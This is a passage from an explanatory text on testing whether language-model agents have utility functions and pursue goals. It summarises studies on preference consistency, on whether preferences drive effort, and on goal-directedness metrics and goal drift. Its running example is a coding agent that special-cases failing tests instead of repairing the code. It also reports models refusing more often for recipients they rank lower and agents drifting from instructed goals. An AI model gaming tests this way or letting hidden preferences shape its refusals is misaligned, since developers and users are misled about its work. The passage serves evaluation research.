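| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It has no settled attitude to the repair and the question, not even indifference |
| Transitivity | If $L \succ M$ and $M \succ N$, then $L \succ N$ | It prefers the repair to the question, the question to the special case, and the special case to the repair |
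| Continuity | If $L \succ M \succ N$, some gamble between $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$ | It ranks the question between the other two, but prefers it to any gamble with even a one-in-a-billion chance of the special case |
| Independence | Mixing $L$ and $M$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | It prefers the repair to the question, but reverses this if either plan has a 50% chance of ending in the same crash |

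The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent with the cycle in the table would pay a little each time to swap the special case for the question, the question for the repair, and the repair for the special case. It would then have the option it started with and less money.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees a utility function $u$ such that

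$$L \succ M \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \sum_o L(o)\,u(o) \;>\; \sum_o M(o)\,u(o)$$

where $L(o)$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $o$. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The converse also holds, so an agent that maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

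We can measure the utilities by offering the agent gambles. We assign the repair a utility of 1 and the special case a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between the question and a gamble that yields the repair with probability 0.53 and otherwise the special case, the question has a utility of 0.53. Without gambles, completeness and transitivity give only a ranking of the three outcomes, and any numbers in the right order represent that ranking equally well.

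The theorem does not imply that the agent calculates utilities. A rule of thumb or a lookup table can satisfy the axioms. The axioms also do not restrict what the agent prefers.

### The triviality objection

The usual objection is that a utility function can fit too easily. For any agent that does not randomize, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which all of its actions are the ones its agent function specifies, and 0 to every other history. The agent always gets 1, so it maximizes this utility function. The same construction works for a calculator or a coding agent that deletes the project. These utilities predict nothing new, because we have to know the whole agent function before we can write them down.

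The same trick removes cycles. Suppose the coding agent's choices form the cycle in the table. Someone could argue that it never faced the same outcome twice, since "the repair when the alternative was the question" differs from "the repair when the alternative was the special case". This turns three outcomes into six, each of which appears in only one comparison, so the cycle disappears.

A test therefore has to define the outcomes before anyone sees the choices. If it defines them too coarsely, a consistent agent can look inconsistent. For example, an agent that asks the developer at 3 p.m. but repairs the function unaided at 3 a.m. is not inconsistent if it takes into account that she is asleep. The tester has to decide which differences count as differences in outcome, and the result means little without that decision. An option's position in the prompt, however, is clearly not part of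 what the agent would get by choosing it, so a choice that flips when the options swap places counts against the agent having a utility function over outcomes.

### Collecting choices and fitting utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test for language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes as short sentences, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". They used a program to pick the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs, and presented each one in both orders. Varying the wording as well guards against a preference that exists only under one phrasing.

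They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, made afresh for every question. The model chooses whichever outcome has the higher draw, so

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Suppose the repair has a mean utility of 1.2, the question 0.5 and the special case −0.3, each with a variance of 0.5. The two variances in any comparison add up to 1, so the denominator is 1 and only the differences matter:

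| Comparison | Difference in mean utility | Probability of choosing the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Repair or question | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Question or special case | 0.8 | 0.79 |
| Repair or special case | 1.5 | 0.93 |

In practice, the tester observes how often the agent makes each choice, and a program searches for the means and variances that make those choices most probable.

Next, the tester uses the fitted utilities to predict choices left out of the fit. Random guessing would get half of them right. The tester also looks for cycles, but an agent with a stable ranking can still produce a few. If the coding agent answers each of the three questions once, with the probabilities in the table, its answers will form a cycle about 9% of the time, even though its mean utilities stay the same. An agent answering at random would form one 25% of the time. Researchers therefore usually look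 for cycles in the options chosen more often in each pair, or in the choice probabilities, rather than in single answers.

A good ranking is still not evidence of expected utility, which requires choices between gambles. With these utilities, an even chance of the repair or the special case is worth

$$0.5 \times 1.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 0.45$$

so the agent should slightly prefer the question, at 0.5. If it usually took the gamble, no change of scale could save the expected-utility description.

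### How consistent the choices are

Large models are quite consistent in simple choices between two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

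Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a more controlled set of outcomes. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). Every model favoured a portfolio over one with a lower return and more risk. For eleven of the models, between 95.7% and 100% of the chains tested were transitive, and the paper lists the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 85.7%.

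A fitted utility function also predicts how models will differ. All twelve were averse to risk, but to degrees that varied by a factor of nearly four. The researchers' formula for the value of a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, is

$$V = \mu - \beta\,(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Take a choice between a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30% and a 14% return with a standard deviation of 40%. With the fitted values of $\beta$, the formula predicts that Qwen 3 (8B) will usually take the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 the safer one.

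Those transitivity scores come from choices corrected for position, which matters a great deal because most of the models strongly favoured one label even when both options were the same portfolio. A model with no position bias would have given each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-4o's score corresponds to a split of more than 99 to 1. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others should not have changed the odds between those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (which is different from the independence axiom), but it did in every model. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A score of 0.3 corresponds to odds that shift by a factor of almost six. The models' order of preference was therefore fairly stable, but the strength of their preferences depended on which other options were available.

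The dollar values that models give are even less consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a traveller or tenant and asked what that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model answers that the traveller would pay at most $400 for a flight priced at $360, and at most $300 for one priced at $220. The cheaper flight then leaves the traveller $80 better off, and the more expensive one $40. If the model's answers fit a single utility function, it should also answer that the traveller would be indifferent between the two flights if the cheaper one cost $40 more.

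The two kinds of question gave results that differed by more than chance variation in 41.7% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2.1% to 12.5%, the results clearly favoured opposite offers. All six models failed the overall test of whether one utility function could reproduce their average answers. Even the best-fitting function was off by 19% to 45% of the typical price for hotels, though only by 2% to 6% for flights and apartments. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so their answers do not directly measure their own. People also answer such questions inconsistently, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

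The least stable results concern moral values. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. They tested each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. In 36 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the more probable choice in every pair. In only 8 sets did the model follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair.

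The choices fit a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets. If a coin decided each of the 21 choices between pairs of the seven options, that would happen about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices had real structure within a set. But swapping the order of the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. For one set of wrongs, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst in one order and the second least bad in the other.

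Averaging can hide this. Suppose an agent chooses among outcomes $x$, $y$ and $z$ with these probabilities:

| | $x$ over $y$ | $y$ over $z$ | $x$ over $z$ | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Reversed order | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking $x$, $y$, $z$ |

Averaging a model's choices across both orders of the options can produce a ranking that neither order produces alone. When Wasson and colleagues averaged all of each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral hierarchy. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that hierarchy did not match the choices in any of their separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also combine both orders before fitting, so their low rate of cycles is evidence about average choices but doesn't show how much a single answer depends on position.

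All five models in the moral test answered without reasoning first, which may make them look worse than they would in a coding agent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), models that reasoned before answering satisfied the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often, and a small Qwen model with reasoning on made choices close to those that maximize expected money. Even with reasoning on, though, that model strongly avoided gambles with unknown odds.

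### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

A questionnaire only shows what a model chooses when asked. If the utilities fitted to those choices describe the model's goals, they should also affect what it does when its work determines the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5.

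They began by fitting utilities for each model in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The utilities fit very well, predicting 94.4% of held-out choices on average and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 fits. Saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility, as one would hope.

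The same models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

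The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. Ties do not count in these percentages:

| Version of the prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for great effort | Same prompt without the request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
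| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering a preferred outcome did not reliably improve any model's work on any of the four tasks. Simply asking for effort helped in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect of preferences, but not with one nearly as large as the effect of asking.

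If effort had no downside for a rational agent, it should do its best for any outcome it values at all, so its essay would be as good for saving one life as for saving a thousand. The models, however, were not doing their best. In the effort comparison, both prompts offered funding for a children's hospital, and asking for effort still improved the text. Offers of highly preferred outcomes did no better than the hospital prompt without that request, winning 48.6% of comparisons.

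Suppose instead that effort has a cost $c$ and raises the chance of winning from $p_0$ to $p_1$. An agent that gains $v$ from the outcome should make the effort when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,v > c$$

If effort raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points but lowers utility by 0.1, it is worthwhile for every outcome worth more than 1. The experiment could miss this threshold if all the outcomes were worth too little. Even then, one might expect larger differences in utility to have larger effects, but Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable trend of that kind. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not lead to better work than a prompt with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays did not help either.

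The simplest interpretation is that these utilities describe how the models answer questions about outcomes and do not act as incentives when they write. This counts heavily against the claim that the agent maximizes the fitted function in all its work. It does not rule out every utility function, because a model that maximizes how well it follows the request would ignore the sponsor and respond to a demand for effort, as these models did. But adding that goal after seeing the result brings back much of the triviality objection, unless the goal also predicts behaviour in new tasks.

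Writing tasks are also an imperfect test. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons ties, so they may have missed small differences in quality. They tended to favour longer texts, and a request for effort made the texts longer, by about 66 words in the reports on technical failures. Part of the 76.8% may therefore reflect a style that the request brings out and the judges like, rather than more effort. The prompts also told the models to leave the sponsor out of the text and to "focus solely" on the topic. A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to disregard the stakes, or it could treat the promised funding as fictional.

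The result for harmful outcomes reduces some of these doubts, because the stakes still changed the quality of the work even though the wording was much the same. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that models had probably learned in training to oppose. The poorer texts could come from a trained reluctance to help such causes, similar to refusal but milder, rather than from a general ranking of outcomes. Cost kept the researchers from testing the most capable models.

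A smaller check on coding, which is closer to the agent in the worked example, gave a similar result. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, models solved 57.7% with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less preferred one and 57.3% with none. A coding agent that ranks the repair above the special case in a questionnaire therefore may not choose the repair when it faces failing tests.

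### Advice, refusals and other choices

Models' preferences predict some of their behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to give money to. The models' advice followed their own preferences almost exactly, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The close match is less surprising given that "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are nearly the same question.

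Refusals are better evidence, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A user could not easily notice this, because each refusal comes with a reason that may have nothing to do with the recipient. When a user wanted help with a reading quiz and promised to donate the winnings, one model was more likely to refuse, and to object that helping would be cheating, if a less preferred recipient would benefit. Another model refused more often for recipients it preferred.

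The quality of the work hardly changed. On the quiz, which used yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark, two models were slightly more accurate when a preferred recipient would benefit. For one of them, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. A third model tended to be less accurate for preferred recipients, and two showed no clear pattern. Slama and colleagues also gave the models tasks with tools, including web research and computer-security puzzles, and found no effect of preferences, though they had too few trials to detect a small one.

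These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. An agent's preferences seem to affect its choices between outcomes and its decisions about whether to help much more than they affect how well it does a task it has accepted. This evidence suggests that a coding agent that favours one calendar library would recommend it, but would not write noticeably worse code when the developer asks for another.

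Slama and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of their preferences, and that influence could return when a request is ambiguous or the training is weaker. Or the preferences may be shallow associations from the training text that never had much influence on behaviour. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes that the preferences will continue to have little influence on behaviour.

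*Value Leakage* (2026) reports contrary evidence from tasks with tools. How far models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive it. The experiments with writing tasks did not find this kind of influence on effort, so the question remains open for coding agents.

A model's questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to its choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares utilities fitted to models' answers with their moves in the final round of economic games, when the models have no later rounds to plan for. The fitted utilities mispredicted the outcomes, most consistently the money the models won for themselves.

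An alternative is to infer the utilities from decisions in the task itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), ask a model how probable it considers each possible state of affairs, record its decision, and then work out which costs would make such decisions optimal. The calendar example shows how this works. When a correct calendar was worth 10 points and an interruption cost 1, asking was better once the probability $q$ of an unusual billing rule exceeded 10%. A tester can run the calculation backwards. Suppose she varies the evidence for the billing rule and finds that the agent starts asking only when it puts $q$ above 30%. If $c$ is the cost that the agent's choices imply for an interruption, then at the switching point

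$$10\,(1 - 0.3) = 10 - c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = 3$$

The agent acts as if interrupting the developer were three times as bad as she thinks it is. Unlike a ranking from a questionnaire, this number comes from the behaviour she wants to predict. She can test it on a new problem, such as an ambiguous time zone, by checking whether the agent again starts asking at about 30%.

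## Testing whether the agent pursues a goal over many steps

A fitted utility function describes choices one at a time, but the coding agent needs many calls to fix a bug. Suppose it ends a 30-call session with some February dates still wrong. It may lack the ability to fix them because it doesn't know the leap-year rule, or it may know the rule but never have checked February. The second failure is a lack of goal-directedness, which is how far the pursuit of a stated goal explains an agent's behaviour. The final test report looks the same in both cases, so a tester needs more than a score to tell them apart.

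### Predicting actions from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantified this idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

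In one example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on the left or the right. The mouse can see the cheese and goes toward it 80% of the time. The utility is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

To test the hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese, one has to work out what the hypothesis predicts. It can't predict perfect behaviour, since an agent may pursue a goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the mouse could have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision $d$ in situation $s$, these policies all have the form

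$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',\, s]}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the mouse moves at random, and the larger $\beta$ is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese. The next step is to find the $\beta$ that best predicts the real mouse. Here that is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 80% for moving towards the cheese. Finally, one compares these predictions with random guessing among the $n_t$ options at each decision:

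$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

The average log probability of the mouse's moves is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The maximum grows with the number of decisions, because a longer run gives an agent more chances to show its goal.

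The same calculation works for a coding agent that can either repair the date function or special-case the tests. Suppose it makes the repair in nine runs out of ten. If all 40 tests are correct, its MEG for correct dates is 0.37. Its MEG for passing tests is zero, because both options pass all 40 tests, so that goal doesn't help predict which one the agent will choose. If two of the tests are wrong, the repair passes 38 tests and the special case passes 40. The agent's MEG for correct dates is still 0.37, but its MEG for passing tests is now also 0.37, because an agent that reliably does badly by some standard scores as high as one that reliably does well. Where this matters, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance.

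They also prove that if an agent can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the distant one, provided every utility function over each outcome is considered. The coding agent affects the calendar's users only by changing files, so any goal-directedness towards the users should be detectable in the files, and the tester doesn't have to wait for users to complain.

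The choice of outcomes matters a great deal. With a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy has the maximum MEG with respect to its own actions. This is the triviality objection again. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The state of the files is a better choice of outcome. Computing MEG also requires running alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for anything large. The experiments by MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 40 squares and no language models.

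An MEG score can also reflect an agent's ability rather than its goal-directedness. Suppose a mouse can't see the cheese and always follows a smell that leads to it 80% of the time. If the analyst assumes this mouse knows where the cheese is, the mouse scores 0.19, the same as the mouse that knew and sometimes wandered off. If the analyst correctly treats the smell as what the mouse perceives, it scores 0.69. The analyst therefore has to know what an agent can perceive and do to measure its goal-directedness correctly.

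### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by measuring a model's abilities separately. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

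Here $R_\pi$ is the agent's total reward on the task, $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the agent's level $c$ of the relevant abilities. The upper reference point is therefore the best average score the agent could reach with its abilities, which may be well below a perfect score.

*Illustration with invented numbers.* A benchmark of calendar repairs has a maximum score of 100. Random edits score 20 on average. Separate tests of the coding agent's skills imply that it would average 80 if it used them fully, and it actually averages 65. Then

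$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{65 - 20}{80 - 20} = 0.75$$

The agent lacks the skills to earn the top 20 points, so missing them doesn't lower its GD. A weaker agent that also averages 65 has a GD of 1 if its skills allow no more than 65. A GD above 1 would mean that the tester had underestimated the agent's skills.

Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models stacking virtual blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and there are three, four or five of them. The four main tasks were:

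| Task | What the model has to do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the highest possible tower from two blocks | It has to measure the blocks, and each measurement is noisy |
| Cognitive effort | Divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | It knows the heights but has to consider many divisions |
| Plan and execute | Build those two towers | One action in five goes wrong at random, and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears |
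| Combined | Build the two towers without knowing the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, they had each model estimate the height of a single block and recorded the errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size, picks the two blocks it believes are highest, and stacks them without further mistakes. The average height of this builder's towers is the upper reference point, and the height of a tower made from two randomly chosen blocks is the lower one.

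Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than other models when it also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not just of the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what its skills allowed.

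These results are now more dated than the method used to get them. Everitt and colleagues ran the models in March and April 2025, and all eight are far behind current ones. They also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies, so the results exclude the kind of model that now runs most coding agents.

The method assumes that a model that can do each part of a task also sees how the parts fit together. If it doesn't, it might do badly on the full task because it lacks an ability that the separate tests don't measure. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on the tasks with two towers they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it makes equally little effort on both, its measured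 skills will be too low and its GD too high.

### Gathering information before acting

The information-gathering task tests whether the agent gathers information before acting, as the textbook definition requires of a rational agent. For example, a rational agent looks before it crosses the road. In the block world, each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Suppose the agent has to choose between a block of 8 cm and one of 9 cm. If it measures each block once, it will pick the shorter one about 20% of the time. If it measures each nine times and compares the averages, it will pick the shorter one 0.6% of the time.

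The models had the information that they could measure a block repeatedly, but all of them took fewer measurements per block when the heights were part of a larger task than when estimating a height was the only task. Everitt and colleagues ruled out context length as an explanation. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built unequal towers without taking any more.

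Taking more measurements did not count against the stated goal, so stopping early was irrational by that standard. But developers may also have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that puts some value on brevity has a reason to take fewer measurements, so it may have stopped at a sensible point given that preference. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to people saving energy. The test is still useful to someone who cares about the stated goal, because it shows how much of that goal the agent gives up for other aims.

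One could test the coding agent in the same way. Suppose that when asked only to list the places where the calendar program uses the date function, it finds all six. When asked to fix the bug, it looks at only two of them before editing the function, and the edit breaks one of the other four. The agent was able to gather information that would have changed its edit, but it didn't. Counting the files it read would not be enough, because an agent can read many files that are irrelevant to its next action.

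### Combining behaviour with probes

An agent can also make a bad move because it is wrong about its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to detect this by looking inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, navigate towards a goal square in mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole maze as text.

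The model mostly behaved as one would expect of something trying to reach the goal. It made more mistakes in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its bad moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since finding a key in a game usually helps the player advance.

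They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. A probe could use the activity just before the model began to reason to reconstruct a rough map of the maze, which placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. On this map, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right. If the map reflects what the model believed, many of its errors came from a poor picture of the maze rather than indifference to the goal.

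Some of the matches behind that figure are luck, because there are only four possible moves and in an open maze two of them are often equally good. Overall, the real maze also accounted for more of the model's moves (about 87%) than the reconstructed map did (82.5%). And a probe can find information that the model never uses. When the researchers altered the model's activity one layer at a time, at the places where the probes had worked, its moves did not change. The moves changed only when they altered all layers at once, at other points in the text. The study therefore offers a promising way to separate mistaken beliefs from weak pursuit of a goal, but not yet good evidence that these particular beliefs drive the model's choices.

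Arghal and colleagues let the model see the whole maze partly because language-model agents, including frontier ones, did poorly when they could see only part of it. The agents kept revisiting squares. This fits the poor information gathering in the block world, but Arghal and colleagues did not measure the models' abilities separately.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Several of their objections start from the mouse example.

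If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one that is just wandering. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero for any outcome the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get in that maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but this is a problem only if one reads a score of zero as the absence of a goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. To test whether the mouse wants cheese, one has to put it in a maze with cheese. Likewise, if a broken test server makes all 40 tests fail whatever the code contains, a developer learns nothing about whether her agent wants them to pass.

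The objection about how finely one describes a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, and the mouse's behaviour so far will fit both versions. MacDermott and colleagues met this problem when they widened the target area in their grid and measured an agent that was optimal for reaching any part of it. Its score for that goal fell, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident. When they searched over possible utility functions, they found a higher score for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest target squares, which the agent had never been built to prefer.

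A tester can distinguish two descriptions of an agent's goal by finding a case where the two goals call for different actions. In the calendar program, the two wrong tests distinguish "make the tests pass" from "get the dates right". No finite set of cases can distinguish all possible descriptions, but a developer usually cares about only a few. Here she needs to know whether the agent will special-case her tests, but not whether it wants correct dates in general or only in calendars.

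Rajcic and Søgaard's third problem arises when there are two mice. If they compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and a mouse walking away from the cheese may be bluffing. The simple causal diagrams behind MEG assume one agent in an environment that doesn't reason about the agent. Game theory can handle two agents, but the calculations grow quickly and require many assumptions about what each agent knows. The same problem arises when a main coding agent and a sub-agent work on the same files, and each leaves a bug alone because it expects the other to fix it. A tester can replace the sub-agent with a fixed script and measure the main agent against that. This makes the measurement possible but doesn't show how the two agents behave together.

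They doubt that probes would do better. Two networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of a goal may lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against work like that of Arghal and colleagues, because they read a model's activity on a particular maze, not its weights.

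Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, but they are open to the view that goal-directedness measures are useful heuristics, as long as researchers state their assumptions explicitly. This is close to Russell and Norvig's position that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems. On this view, a GD of 0.75 describes the combination of an agent, a task and a list of skills, and it is useful if it predicts what the agent will do on the next task.

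### Goal drift

All these measures average over a run, so they can miss an agent that starts well and gradually drifts from its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions gave it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then received news stories and emails from colleagues that favored profits, but none told it to change its goal. The drift score is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it puts into them under pressure. If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$.

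All four models drifted to some extent. When the goal was stated plainly, drift scores under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.93, depending on the model and the goal. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the scores.

Drift was worse in another version, where the agent first had to make money as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then return to that goal. The longer the first phase, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones.

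The drift does not seem to come mainly from the instructions being far back in the context by then. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They suggest that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, as one might expect of a system that first learned to continue documents. Most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

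Better models have largely solved the original problem but not the underlying one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the same kind of pressure, none of the newer models drifted noticeably in 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after that model had already drifted. Their score depends only on what the fund currently holds, so an agent can recover:

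$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{suitable holdings} - \text{unsuitable holdings}}{\text{total budget}}$$

A fund with 70% of its money in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones scores 0.3. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably brought the score back to zero. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly made it worse. Other models identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. After a long first phase with a different goal, most models invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing holdings and the same models had managed to sell them elsewhere, so they had the ability but didn't use it.

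Unclear instructions explain part of the effect. GPT-5 mini reliably recovered only when it was told explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held. In a separate test, the researchers swapped the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the same model with reasoning usually switched. How well a model obeyed its standing instructions over a user's contradictory ones poorly predicted whether it drifted. The researchers also tested models in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

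These models, too, are no longer the newest, but the situation is common in coding. A harness may switch to a different model halfway through a session, or a developer may give a new agent the transcript of an old one. If the earlier model special-cased two failing tests, the transcript contains two examples of "the agent" doing so. A model that would have repaired the function in a fresh session might then special-case the third test. Some test runs should therefore start from such a transcript, to check whether the agent undoes the earlier special cases as well as avoiding new ones.

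### Consistent errors and scattered errors

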